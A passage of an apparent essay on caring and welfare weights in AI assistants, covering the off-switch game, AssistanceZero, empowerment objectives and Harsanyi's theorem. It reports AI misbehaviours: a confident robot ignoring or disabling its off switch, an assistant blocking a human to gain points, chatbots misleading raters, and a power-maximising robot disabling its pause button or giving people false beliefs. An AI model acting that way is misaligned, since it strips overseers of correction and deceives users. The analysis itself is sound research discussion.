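Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. Dana will stop the robot only if the plan would harm her, and the robot's goal is also to avoid harming her, so it loses nothing by letting her decide and gains information from her decision.

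This depends on her choice being connected with what is good for her. If lightning were to switch the robot off half the time, whatever the plan was worth, waiting would have a value of only 2. People are more reliable than lightning, but they make mistakes. If Dana makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, deferring is worth

0.8 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × (−20) = 3.2

which is less than 4, so the robot tidies the desk without asking. It defers only if she errs less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, Dana would wrongly stop the good plan 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, and deferring would be worth about 5.4.

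"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot should not always defer to a human. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give her an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and she doesn't know enough to correct it.

### Deference that fades

By the same reasoning, the robot defers less as it learns. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that tidying the desk is a good idea.

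| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 0.99 certainty, almost any human error is enough to make the robot ignore the human. With complete certainty, the robot gains nothing by deferring to her, even if she makes no mistakes.

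One reply is that a robot that has learned what Dana wants no longer needs her correction. This is right if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it is 99 per cent sure that Dana wants an action when the evidence supports only 80 per cent, and Dana errs 10 per cent of the time. By the robot's figures, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it acts. By the correct figures, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so it should have deferred.

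Another reply, in a footnote by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that a robot could know the human's utility function perfectly and still not know some fact about the world that she knows. For example, Dana may know that the papers on the desk belong to a visitor. This gives the robot a lasting reason to consult her, provided it allows for the possibility that it doesn't know all the facts, as well as for uncertainty about her wishes.

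A designer might also make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for itself whether tidying the desk would help, and then decide, that would be worth 8 by its calculation, much more than deferring to Dana when Dana errs 40 per cent of the time. The off-switch result therefore shows that an uncertain machine has a reason to defer when asking is the best way to find out, but not that uncertainty alone will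 keep a machine under human control.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The human player wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. Here θ is the plan of the house, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

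Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a standard trial-and-error method, and it learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points. The score also depended on what the human did, so it gave the assistant little information about its own actions. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this might be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. With that change, the human and the assistant no longer share one reward, and the assistant has something like its own payoff.

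The new method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions. The procedure is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

The assistant also needs a simulated human to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Those trained only to earn points built houses much faster than real people, while those trained to imitate recordings of five people were too slow. They chose one that combined imitation with planning and built at about human speed. They then compared assistants trained in different ways, using simulated games with houses the assistants had not seen before.

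| Assistant | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90% |
| Predicts what the human would do next | 240 | 2% | 90% |
| Same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 90% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 93% |

In a user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated helpfulness at 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke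 one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

This is good evidence that software can solve an assistance game with a huge number of possible goals and that the resulting assistant helps people. But the researchers gave participants a house to copy, so the goal was definite, unchanging and easy to score. Few things that people want from an assistant are like this. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with task descriptions in place of house plans, but they have not tried it.

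### What can be guaranteed?

A method that works in Minecraft might fail elsewhere, so Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) looked for provable guarantees in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their version, the human and the assistant play many rounds, and the human's preference can change between rounds. In each round, she sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant learns the size of the reward, but not what it would have been for a different response.

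Success is measured by "assistance regret", which compares the total reward the human and assistant earned with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. Finding that pair by trying every possibility is impractical, because even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give about 30 billion pairs.

Their learning methods run in a reasonable time and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best pair's reward in the long run. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63 per cent grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand how to read sequences of the human's actions as instructions, the total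 grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of T. In these methods, the human changes strategy only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt.

These guarantees assume that the human follows a particular learning method, which real people may not do. They also assume that her sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist well is much more limited if her preferences can depend on what has already happened in the game. So the guarantees don't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants, such as a music service that gradually shapes a listener's taste.

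### When the assistant starts with the wrong idea

A wrong first guess can leave the human unable to correct the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) illustrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with shapes made of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. Dana, the human, places one block, and then the robot places the last one.

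Suppose Dana wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that she wants the tall one. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always put the block there, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time. Its probability for the wide shape becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

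The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If Dana had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape, so she gets the tall shape whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below a third, however rational it assumes her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that Dana chooses her block partly to inform it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would be unambiguous. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. If Dana reasons well enough, the robot builds what she wants even if it had assigned a 99 per cent probability to the tall shape beforehand.

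They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible solution whenever each goal has actions that identify it and the human loses nothing by taking them. The paperclip game doesn't meet this condition, since Dana had to give up 0.02 to make herself understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation on the block example, not with people.

People may not be teaching, however. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes actions at face value, paired with a human who teaches, does better than a robot that expects teaching, paired with a human who doesn't teach. In the paperclip game with θ at 0.49, the first pair earns 51. The second earns 46.92, because Dana makes two staples and the robot greatly overestimates how much she likes staples.

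Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot which expects teaching responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control. Their block example supports this, but such a robot can perform worse when people don't teach. Suppose 80 per cent of users want the tall shape, nobody teaches, and each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The robot that takes actions at face value earns an average of 1.6 points, because it always builds the tall shape. The robot that expects teaching earns 1.2, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. However, once users learn how the robot that expects teaching will interpret them, they can all get the shape they want, whereas a fifth of them never can with the other robot.

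Neither robot can learn what the person wants if that wish isn't among the possibilities it considers. If a kitchen robot considers only tea and coffee, and its owner wants to be left alone, the probability it gives to that wish starts at zero and stays there. The robot will interpret her irritation as weak evidence about whether she wants tea. Designers can include more possibilities, but this makes the calculations harder, and designers can't include a wish they haven't thought of.

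### Does the assistant care about the human?

In an assistance game, the assistant's only objective is to maximise the human's reward, so it has no reward of its own for a welfare weight to balance against the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where an employee's aims differ from her employer's because she has wishes of her own. The assistant acts against the human's wishes only when it doesn't know what they are.

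Of the five marks of caring, acting for the other's own sake is the one the assistant comes closest to showing. Ann had no use for a pill that would only make her believe Ben was well. Similarly, an assistant that solves the game would gain nothing by only making Dana believe it had helped her, because its reward depends on θ and not on her approval. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as an advantage over the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that human raters like and so encourages chatbots to mislead the raters. But training still requires a way to calculate the reward. For chatbots, they suggest using another language model that knows the task, and a chatbot might learn to mislead that model too.

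Whether the assistant aims at Dana's good depends on what θ stands for. In Minecraft it stands for a house, and elsewhere it might stand for what she wants, what would make her life go well or what she would choose after careful thought. Christian points out that a machine that infers θ from a compulsive gambler's behaviour will help him gamble. Christian also thinks that adopting another person's goals is only part of caring for them, since carers often give help that nobody asked for and sometimes have to refuse a request.

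The assistant serves whoever fills the role of "the human" in the game, so it isn't attached to Dana in particular. If Dana moves out and Eve moves in, the assistant starts again from P₀ and learns Eve's θ. If both women have the same θ, it has no reason to treat them differently. A designer could name Dana in the reward function, and the assistant would then keep serving her after she moved out, but it would do so because the designer wrote the objective that way, not because of its history with Dana.

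The assistant's concern for Dana can't fade when she is difficult, because the game's definition fixes how much her wishes matter to it. Learning changes only what the assistant believes about those wishes. This makes its concern more reliable than that of a friend whose interest may wane. The assistant also doesn't have to sustain its concern, as Frankfurt thought carers must, and looking after Dana doesn't make that concern grow, as Gopnik thinks it often does in humans.

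The assistant does pay attention to Dana, and it can do so without being asked. It updates its belief after everything she does, and it asks a question if the answer is likely to improve its choices enough to outweigh the reward lost by asking. But if nothing it could learn about her would change what it does, it has no reason to find out how she is. The model also contains nothing that corresponds to feeling. If the assistant makes a mistake it can't undo, the lost reward doesn't affect its later choices.

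It is hardest to say whether the assistant would keep caring if doing so left it worse off, because it has no payoff of its own to lose. When it lets Dana switch it off, it gives up nothing it values. The 0 in the off-switch game is her payoff from an inactive robot and doesn't include any loss to the robot.

Some people think this makes the assistant more altruistic than any human. In a 2016 article in Scientific American, Russell wrote that the machine should have "no purpose of its own", and he discussed "purely altruistic machines" in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the interview he compared his first principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's third law tells a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Russell considers this law unnecessary. A robot that exists only to serve people already has a reason to avoid damage,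 since a broken robot is no use to them.

On this view, sacrifice is only evidence of care. We look for it in people because they have other interests that might outweigh their care, but a person who was never tempted to put herself first would not care any less. This fits Dziewulski and Woźny's way of comparing altruists, since no recipient would prefer another chooser to an assistant that knows θ exactly and has no other aim.

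Kitcher's definition gives the opposite result, because it requires an altruist's desire to differ from the one she would have had if nobody else were affected. If nothing the assistant did affected Dana, all its actions would be worth the same to it, so it has no desire of its own that her needs could alter. Kitcher wrote his definition for creatures with lives of their own, so one could argue that it doesn't apply to the assistant.

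I'm persuaded by the argument that an agent shouldn't count as uncaring merely because it has nothing to sacrifice. But having no rival aim can't be enough for caring, because a thermostat has no aim except the temperature of the room, and we don't regard it as caring.

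## Should a caring agent serve wants, wellbeing or the power to choose?

An assistance game leaves the designer to decide what the human's reward stands for. This decision matters most when people want things that are bad for them. Suppose a toddler wants to push a fork into an electrical socket. A helper that infers his goal and adopts it will hand him the fork, whereas a parent will take it away.

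### Four reasons to refuse

Christian suggests four ways to justify the parent's refusal, without choosing between them. Each would require a different reward function in a machine that looked after people.

The parent may have goals of her own that override the child's. If pushing the fork in is worth 1 to him and keeping him alive is worth 1,000 to her, the total is higher if she stops him. A designer who copied this would give the carer its own reward in addition to the human's, and the two could conflict. Christian sees a communal version in chatbots that refuse to help with bombs or fraud, where helping would violate the preferences of the state, the company or the people who rated the chatbots' answers. Those refusals mainly protect others. The argument is a weak defence of refusing for the child's sake, because a parent who confiscates a drum to get some quiet is also acting on her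 own goals.

The parent may instead be serving the adult her child will become, who will be glad that someone stopped him. The reward is then a later judgement rather than a present wish. Suppose Dana asks her household robot for another episode at one in the morning. It is worth 3 to her now, but tomorrow she will rate it at −4. A robot that serves her present wish plays the episode, while one that serves tomorrow's judgement suggests bed. However, if the second robot can talk Dana into being pleased with whatever it did, it scores well without helping her. The designer therefore also has to specify which changes in her outlook are legitimate.

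People also have conflicting goals, and a carer may try to serve the higher ones. Dana wants to watch the episode, but she also wants to be awake for her daughter's school play. The reward function would have to keep these wants separate and rank them, and her behaviour is poor evidence for the ranking because at one in the morning she acts on the stronger urge. Christian cites Joel Lehman's 2023 paper "Machine Love" as an early attempt at this. Lehman argues that machine learning mostly serves what people want in the moment because that is easy to measure. He proposes, drawing on positive psychology and psychotherapy, that a loving machine would unconditionally support people in pursuing their own growth, and he tries the idea out in small experiments with language models. Such a machine would need to recognise growth, but even good therapists may disagree about whether a patient who leaves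 her job is growing or avoiding her problems.

Finally, the parent may be serving the child's wellbeing, whatever he thinks of it now or later. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and liking depend on different systems in the brain, so Dana can crave an episode she won't enjoy. A reward function for wellbeing needs a theory of what makes a life go well and some way to measure it. Christian points out that Netflix's developers know a lot about what people click on but much less about whether a late night of television did them any good.

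### What preferences leave out

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by using the preferences Dana would have if she knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It works when Dana is mistaken about the facts, but they argue that even well-informed preferences can't capture everything people value.

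A preference doesn't show the reason behind it, as with Maya's even split of her £10. If Dana takes the stairs hoping to meet a neighbour, a robot that knows only her choice can't predict what she would want in a building with no neighbours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, such as health or honesty. She then weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then chooses. A machine that learned the separate values could better predict what she would want in new situations.

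People can't always rank their options by weighing them. In one example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. Philosophers test for this by improving one option slightly. If the two were equally good, she would prefer moving once it came with an extra £100, but she will probably be as torn as before. If so, no utility function can represent her preferences. It would have to give staying and moving the same number, because she prefers neither, and give moving with £100 a higher one, which would mean that she prefers it to staying.

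Preferences also adapt to circumstances. A girl whose village has no school may stop wanting an education, and a machine that serves her present preferences will not offer her one. But a machine free to change people's preferences could make its job easier by teaching them to want less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that better information doesn't always settle which preferences to serve, since some preference changes don't come from learning or reasoning.

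Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that reward functions are adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they recommend training the machine to meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what Dana wants, put her values before her immediate requests when the two conflict, and refuse to harm others for her. When Dana faces a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. This describes good conduct more faithfully than a single score does, but it doesn't settle how far the assistant may go in putting her values before her requests. The researchers think society will have to decide what the standards are.

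### Tying a child's shoes

Several researchers have tried to turn helping people to manage for themselves into a formal objective. Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, defines caring actions as those that maximise the other person's utility at a later time, when that person has to act alone. Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The cognitive science of caregiving*, describe a version with two periods. In the first, carer and learner are together. In the second, the learner is alone. An ordinary helper picks the action c that maximises

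E[utility now | c]

but a carer picks the one that maximises

E[utility when alone | c]

where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose a father can either tie his son's shoes for ten days or spend those days teaching him to tie them. If the father ties them, the ten days are worth 50 to the boy, but the next ten, when the boy is alone, are worth nothing because he still can't tie his shoes. If the father teaches him, the first ten days are worth only 20, because learning is slow and frustrating, but the next ten are worth 50.

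| What the father maximises | Tying | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The boy's utility in the first ten days | 50 | 20 |
| His utility over all twenty days | 50 | 70 |
| His utility in the ten days alone | 0 | 50 |

The father's welfare weight on his son can be the same in every row, but which action counts as care depends on the time horizon. If the father counts every day equally, teaching is better as long as the boy will have more than six days alone, since 20 + 5 × 6 = 50. Discounting can reverse this. With the cleaning robot's earlier factor of 0.95 per step, applied daily, tying is better over the twenty days, by 40.13 to 40.08. At 0.96, teaching is better, by 44.6 to 41.9. An engineer who chose the factor only to make training run smoothly would also have determined whether the robot teaches.

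People seem to reason in roughly this way. Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, modelled a carer who plans around what the learner knows. As the model predicted, participants gave up immediate efficiency to improve a learner's knowledge, but only when that knowledge would be useful later. For example, a father may as well tie his son's laces if the boy will wear slip-on shoes from next week.

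Carers can have the right aim and still do too much. If the boy's chance of learning in ten days is p, teaching is worth 20 + 50p, which beats tying when p is above 0.6. A father who thinks p is 0.4 when it is really 0.8 will take over, because he expects 40 from teaching when he should expect 60. Gopnik and colleagues describe research by Reut Shachnai and Julia Leonard with more than 400 American parents and their preschool children. Parents often misjudged what their children could do and how much they would gain from trying, and so intervened when they didn't need to.

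The objective has its own faults. Taken literally, it gives no weight to the boy's happiness while he is learning. Suppose harsh lessons were worth −100 to him in the first period and 51 in the second, while gentler lessons were worth 20 and 50. A father who counted only the second period would choose the harsh lessons. Giving both periods some weight fixes this, but someone has to choose the weights. A hospice patient may have no later period of independence, in which case the objective would rank all treatment equally. For elderly people, Kleiman-Weiner shifts the aim from increasing their abilities to preserving them. This helps when treating a stiff hip, but it doesn't help in choosing care for the last week of life.

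Maximising someone's later utility also leaves open what utility is. If utility means getting what one wants, and the boy would want only sweets when left on his own, then teaching him to open the cupboard would count as care.

### Assistance that keeps options open

Kleiman-Weiner says that a carer can't maximise someone's later utility directly, and that the best strategy is generally too hard to compute. One of the approximations he suggests is to increase what the person will be able to do. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of this called empowerment. If A is a person's action and S′ is the state that results, it is

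the maximum of I(A; S′)

over all the ways she could choose her actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing her action reveals about the result. Suppose Dana can go through any of four doors. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block three of them, it is 0. It is also 0 if all the doors are open but a faulty wheelchair takes her through one at random, because her choices then make no difference.

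Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to raise an approximation of this number without telling them the person's goal. Such an assistant moves the boxes so that Dana can get to the room she wants herself, rather than carrying her there. The experiments, some with real users, suggest that inferring the goal works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct, but that when the list is long or wrong, people succeed more often with an assistant that increases their empowerment. This approach could avoid the kitchen robot's problem of considering only tea and coffee when its owner wants to be left alone.

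But people often want fewer options, or want things that limit their options, such as marriage or medical school. Dana may ask the robot to lock away her phone for the weekend so that she can finish a book, and a robot that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to refuse. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes this as perhaps the main risk of its method, since pursuing one goal can limit a person's capacity to pursue others.

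An assistant can also increase one person's options by taking away someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms. The researchers trained assistants to help one simulated user in a grid of walls and movable boxes, and compared a bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and their training objective made a large difference.

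Someone may also keep every option but be led into choices that are bad by her own standards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations with AI assistants, treats this as a separate kind of disempowerment that concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A user might be pressured, without realising it, to accept that economic needs override environmental protection, even though she can still think and act as well as before. Counting the outcomes she could bring about would not detect the problem.

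### Measuring power across many possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that refers to goals but doesn't require the robot to form any belief about which goals a person has. It considers many goals she might have. For each one, the robot estimates V, the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, given her limited rationality and the way others behave. Her power in bits is

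log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that a person can reach reliably. If Dana can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If she can choose between two coin tosses with four different results between them, she can reach each result with probability one half. The sum is then 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0.

To combine several people, let X be each person's sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of goals she can choose to reach. The robot's reward at each moment is

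−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^η

where η is slightly above 1 and discourages the robot from trading people's power at one time for power at another. Suppose Ann and Ben have two options each, so that the expression in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot left Ann with one option and gave Ben a million, it would be 1 + 0.000001, and the reward would be slightly lower. No gain for Ben can make up for taking away Ann's last choice.

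Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this from axioms. For instance, adding a goal that someone can't reach must not change her power, and her total power across two unconnected situations must equal the sum of her power in each. They take inspiration from Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be. They also contrast their method with assistance games, which assume that a true utility function exists and that the machine can identify it.

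Because the measure allows for human error, a robot that uses it won't keep adding options. Suppose Dana has a 60 per cent chance of picking the option she wants from a menu of six, but only a 28 per cent chance from a menu of twenty. Her power is 6 × 0.6² ≈ 2.2 with the shorter menu and 20 × 0.28² ≈ 1.6 with the longer one, so the shorter menu gives her more power. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. In a small simulation where a locked door blocked a person's way, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without guessing where the person wanted to go.

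The paper also describes less attractive behaviour. The robot would give someone a dangerous tool only if it expected her not to hurt herself with it. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually leave only the pause button working, because a destroyed robot could never help anyone again. If it estimated that it was very useful, it might disable the pause button too, which would deny people the important choice of stopping it, even though it is designed to give them many choices.

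The measure also depends on which goals the designer includes. If each colour of sock counts as a goal, a drawer of sixteen colours gives Dana 4 bits of power, while a ramp that lets her choose between going out and staying in gives her 1. Sen objected to measures of freedom that only count options, because a choice among dreadful things is worth less than a choice among good ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals. This would probably favour the ramp, and the robot would still need no information about Dana's own aims, but it brings back a judgement about what people want and applies it to everyone.

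### Whose decision is it?

Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *The Social Science of Caregiving*, find all three targets in ordinary care. A carer may try to increase another person's wellbeing, serve what that person thinks is in their own interest, or give them the resources to pursue their own goals. One example they mention is an elderly parent who is determined to stay in a house that may no longer be safe.

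Suppose a man values eight activities that he can still do at home, but living there carries a 30 per cent chance of a fall that would leave him with only one. In a safer flat he would certainly have five. A carer who serves his wants helps him stay, while one who serves his physical wellbeing presses him to move. Heitzig and Potham's power formula, with η set to 1 for simplicity, also favours moving, which scores −1/5 = −0.2, while staying scores −(0.7/8 + 0.3/1) = −0.39. Staying would give him more activities on average, 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, but the formula heavily penalises the loss of nearly all his options. An agent that uses a power measure can therefore be as paternalistic as one that uses a wellbeing measure, if it may act without his consent.

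Serving the old man's wants avoids paternalism but risks indulgence. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", which Christian discusses, a house does everything for a family. When the father plans to switch it off for a while, one of the children asks in horror whether he will have to tie his own shoes. By meeting each request, the house has left the children less able to live without it. But it would be hard to justify treating the old man like those children. He has had decades to learn how much his home matters to him, and he may not have time to form new habits in a flat.

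The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that the right form of altruism depends partly on how capable the other party is. He distinguishes care for someone's welfare as the altruist defines it, cooperation with their efforts to achieve their own goals, and deference to their instructions. Care mainly suits infants, animals and others who are much less capable or can't decide for themselves. Cooperation suits equals, who may have different ideas about welfare and can't be sure of one another's motives. Deference suits leaders or institutions that are more capable and have earned trust. Ngo regards the three as complementary, and each has a typical failure. Care can cause conflict when an altruist imposes it on equals. Cooperation can fail when someone who cares only about future people's ability to get what they want creates people who want very little. Deference can be exploited by an untrustworthy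 leader.

This explains why the toddler's parent takes the fork and why a friend would only argue with the old man about his stairs. It is more worrying when applied to machines, because designers usually want an assistant to defer to its users, and Ngo thinks deference is unnatural for an agent much more capable than the people it serves. But greater capability alone does not entitle a machine to treat adults as parents treat toddlers. A grandmaster who can see a beginner's best move is not entitled to play it for her, and a doctor who knows more than the old man about falls still needs his consent. Adults can usually understand the advice, and they have to live with the result. A designer who accepts this has to limit what the machine may do without permission, as well as choose what it should maximise.

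## How are welfare weights built into agents that affect many others?

Unlike an assistant with only one user, a program that manages a hospital's waiting list has to weigh people's interests against each other, because it can't move one patient up without moving another down. Its designers need a social welfare function, which combines the patients' interests into one ranking of possible outcomes. The best-known argument for making this function a weighted sum of individual utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

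### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose a machine makes decisions that affect only Ann and Ben. Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, assumes three things:

1. Ann and Ben each choose between gambles consistently, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives each of them a utility function.
2. The machine also chooses between gambles consistently.
3. The machine respects agreement. If Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two options, so is the machine. If an option is better for one of them and no worse for the other, the machine prefers it.

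It follows that the machine ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. To see why, suppose it assigns a value of 10 to an outcome that gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, a value of 20 to one that gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and a value of 0 to one that gives both of them 0. Now consider an outcome that gives each of them 5 for certain. A coin toss between the first two outcomes also gives each of them 5 on average. Ann and Ben are therefore indifferent between the toss and the certain outcome, and so the machine must be too. It values the toss halfway between 10 and 20, so it must value the certain outcome at 15. This is what we get from

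Ann's utility + 2 × Ben's utility

and similar comparisons give the same formula for every other pair of utilities. Both weights have to be positive because the machine prefers any change that helps one person without hurting the other. With a thousand people, the sum has a thousand terms.

The weights of 1 and 2 come from the values the machine assigned to the outcomes at the start. If it had assigned 2,000 instead of 20 to Ben's 10, Ben's weight would have been 200, and all three assumptions would still hold. The weights also depend on the units, as Ann's weight on Ben did, so we can't say whether the machine favours Ben without a common scale for his utility and Ann's.

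Harsanyi suggested imagining that one has an equal chance of being each person affected. This gives everyone equal weight, but one still has to judge how being Ann, with Ann's tastes, compares with being Ben, with his. A more mechanical method is to score each person's worst option as 0 and their best as 1. Suppose Ann slightly prefers blue office walls to green ones, and blue paint gives Ben headaches. Ann scores blue at 1 and green at 0, Ben does the reverse, and the totals are equal. Now suppose a third option is to turn off the heating, which Ann would hate but Ben would mind less than blue paint. Ann now scores the cold office at 0, green at 0.95 and blue at 1, while Ben still scores green at 1 and blue at 0. Green's total is now 1.95 and blue's is 1, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about the paint. An engineer who rescales users' ratings this way is also choosing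 welfare weights, perhaps without realising it.

Some critics reject the assumption that the machine should treat gambles as individuals do. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same kidney equally. A machine that gives them equal weight is indifferent between giving it to Ann, to Ben or to the winner of a coin toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer because it gives each of them a chance. Harsanyi's second assumption rules out preferring the toss, since a gamble can't be better than all its possible results. A defender can treat "Ben loses a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ben never had a chance", but then someone has to decide how much that difference is worth.

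### Sum, product or worst off?

Suppose we do have a common scale, and a machine must choose between giving Ann 9 and Ben 1 and giving them 5 and 4. Three common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Ann 9, Ben 1 | Ann 5, Ben 4 | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two numbers | 10 | 9 | 9 and 1 |
| Multiply them | 9 | 20 | 5 and 4 |
| Take the smaller one | 1 | 4 | 5 and 4 |

Multiplying the two numbers and taking the smaller one can favour different options. If Ann could have 12 and Ben 3, the product would rise from 20 to 36, but the smaller number would fall from 4 to 3. Economists associate the worst-off rule with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied a principle of this kind to a society's basic institutions, not to single decisions.

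The mathematician John Nash proposed the product rule in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. It doesn't require Ann's and Ben's welfare to be measured in a common unit. If we triple all of Ben's numbers, both products triple and their order stays the same, whereas the sums change from 10 and 9 to 12 and 17, which reverses their order. But the product depends on where each person's scale starts. Nash measured gains from what each side would have if they failed to agree, which can reward threats. If Ann can credibly threaten to leave Ben at −20 unless he agrees, Ben gains 21 from the unequal allocation and 24 from the more equal one. The products are 9 × 21 = 189 and 5 × 24 = 120, so the rule favours the allocation that gives Ann 9.

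*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) objects that adding up welfare can require extreme sacrifices, such as a healthy person giving a kidney to a stranger. But multiplying welfares or maximising the lowest one can require the same sacrifice. Suppose the donation lowers the donor's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises the patient's from 1 to 8. The sum rises from 11 to 16, the product from 10 to 64, and the lowest welfare from 1 to 8. Most people would object to taking the kidney because the donor hasn't agreed to it, and none of these rules takes consent into account.

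### Small weights and large numbers

When a decision affects many people, even a tiny welfare weight can determine the result. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* illustrates this with ten million rich people in one country and ten million poor people abroad. Each rich person has a hundred times the wealth of each poor person, and welfare is the logarithm of wealth, so $100 does a poor person about a hundred times as much good as it does a rich one.

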